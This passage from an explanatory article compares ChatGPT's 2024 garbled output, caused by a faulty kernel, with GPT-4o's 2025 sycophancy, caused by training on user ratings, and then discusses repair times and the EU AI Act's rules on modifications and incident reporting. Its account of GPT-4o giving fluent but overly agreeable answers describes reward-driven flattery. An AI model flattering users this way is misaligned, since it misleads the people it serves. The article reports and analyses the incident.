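The cause was new training. OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial, including a reward signal (a score that training pushes the model to increase) based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes rate agreeable answers higher. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

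| | ChatGPT's nonsense, 2024 | GPT-4o's sycophancy, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What changed | Kernels, in an optimization | Weights, in new training |
| Copies affected | Those in certain GPU configurations | Presumably all that loaded the update |
| What users saw | Obvious nonsense | Fluent but overly agreeable answers |
| Tests before release | Not disclosed | Mostly good results; some testers had doubts |
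| Time until OpenAI recognized the problem | Within a day of the change | About two days after the full rollout |
| Repair | Unspecified fix, probably within 80 minutes of the first notice | New instructions, then a rollback that took about 24 hours |

Before the 2025 release, some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but the benchmarks looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. OpenAI released it, and later called this the wrong decision. A trial that measures whether users like the answers is badly suited to catching a model that tells them what they want to hear. It would have been much better at catching ChatGPT's 2024 nonsense, which hardly anyone would have rated highly, as long as the trial included the faulty configurations.

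The rollout began on Thursday, 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, which reduced much of the effect. This worked because the model could still follow instructions. A new system prompt would have done little about the 2024 fault, because software that picks the wrong tokens garbles the output however well the model has processed its instructions.

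On Monday, OpenAI began restoring the previous version. The old weights already existed, but OpenAI took about a day to restore them so that it could keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems. A kernel is not always quicker to repair than a model. OpenAI never said whether its 2024 fix was a rollback, and Anthropic took days or weeks to reverse its faulty serving changes in 2025, mostly because it had trouble finding them. Repair time seems to depend more on how quickly engineers can identify the change responsible than on whether it was in the weights.

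The two updates also did different kinds of damage. The training update gave GPT-4o a consistent new tendency that showed in coherent answers on many subjects. In the 2024 transcripts, ChatGPT's ability to write coherently had broken down, but nothing in them suggests that it had acquired a new tendency like GPT-4o's. Serving faults in other systems have mostly caused similar but smaller failures, such as wrong sums, stray words or weaker code. A kernel could in principle push a model's answers in a particular direction, for example by always suppressing the same token, but training is far more likely to change a chatbot's personality.

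OpenAI explained the later incident much better. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was short, although ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users, but a longer account followed on 2 May. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, Willison called the first statement "relatively thin" and compared the second to a good report on an outage, except that the fault was in the model's personality. OpenAI never published a longer account of the February 2024 incident.

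OpenAI listed "There's no such thing as a 'small' launch" among its lessons and promised to announce even subtle updates to the models in ChatGPT. That promise would cover another GPT-4o update, but a new kernel is arguably not a model update, so OpenAI might still not announce a change like the one in 2024.

### How EU law treats a serving change

The EU's AI Act, which took effect after the episode, doesn't exempt changes that leave the weights alone. It defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not plan for in the initial conformity assessment, the check that a high-risk system must pass before sale, and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. High-risk systems must meet accuracy requirements, so a faulty kernel in a high-risk hiring tool could qualify. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) gives a comparable example,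 in which an employer adjusts a hiring tool's settings and its risks may shift "even though no code or training data has changed". It is unclear whether a bug would count if it came from a routine optimization that the provider had planned for. ChatGPT's position is even less clear, because general-purpose systems usually have no initial assessment to compare a change with, and CERRE concludes the test doesn't carry over to them in the same form. In June 2026, the European Commission was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the duties for high-risk uses such as hiring are now due to apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned.

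The Act's rules on reporting incidents depend on the harm, whichever component failed. A serious incident is a malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Providers of high-risk systems must report such incidents, and so must providers of general-purpose models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk. The press described confused and sometimes frightened users in February 2024 but none of these harms, so OpenAI would probably not have had to report the episode even if the Act had applied. The rules are harder to apply to a fault that makes a medical tool slightly less accurate on some machines, because nobody may be able to connect a patient's injury with a particular wrong answer.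 Responsibility is also unclear when one company's update harms another company's product. In an example from CERRE, a planned update makes a hospital's surgical risk tool more accurate, but a separate warning system that relies on the tool's scores becomes less reliable, although nobody has changed that system.
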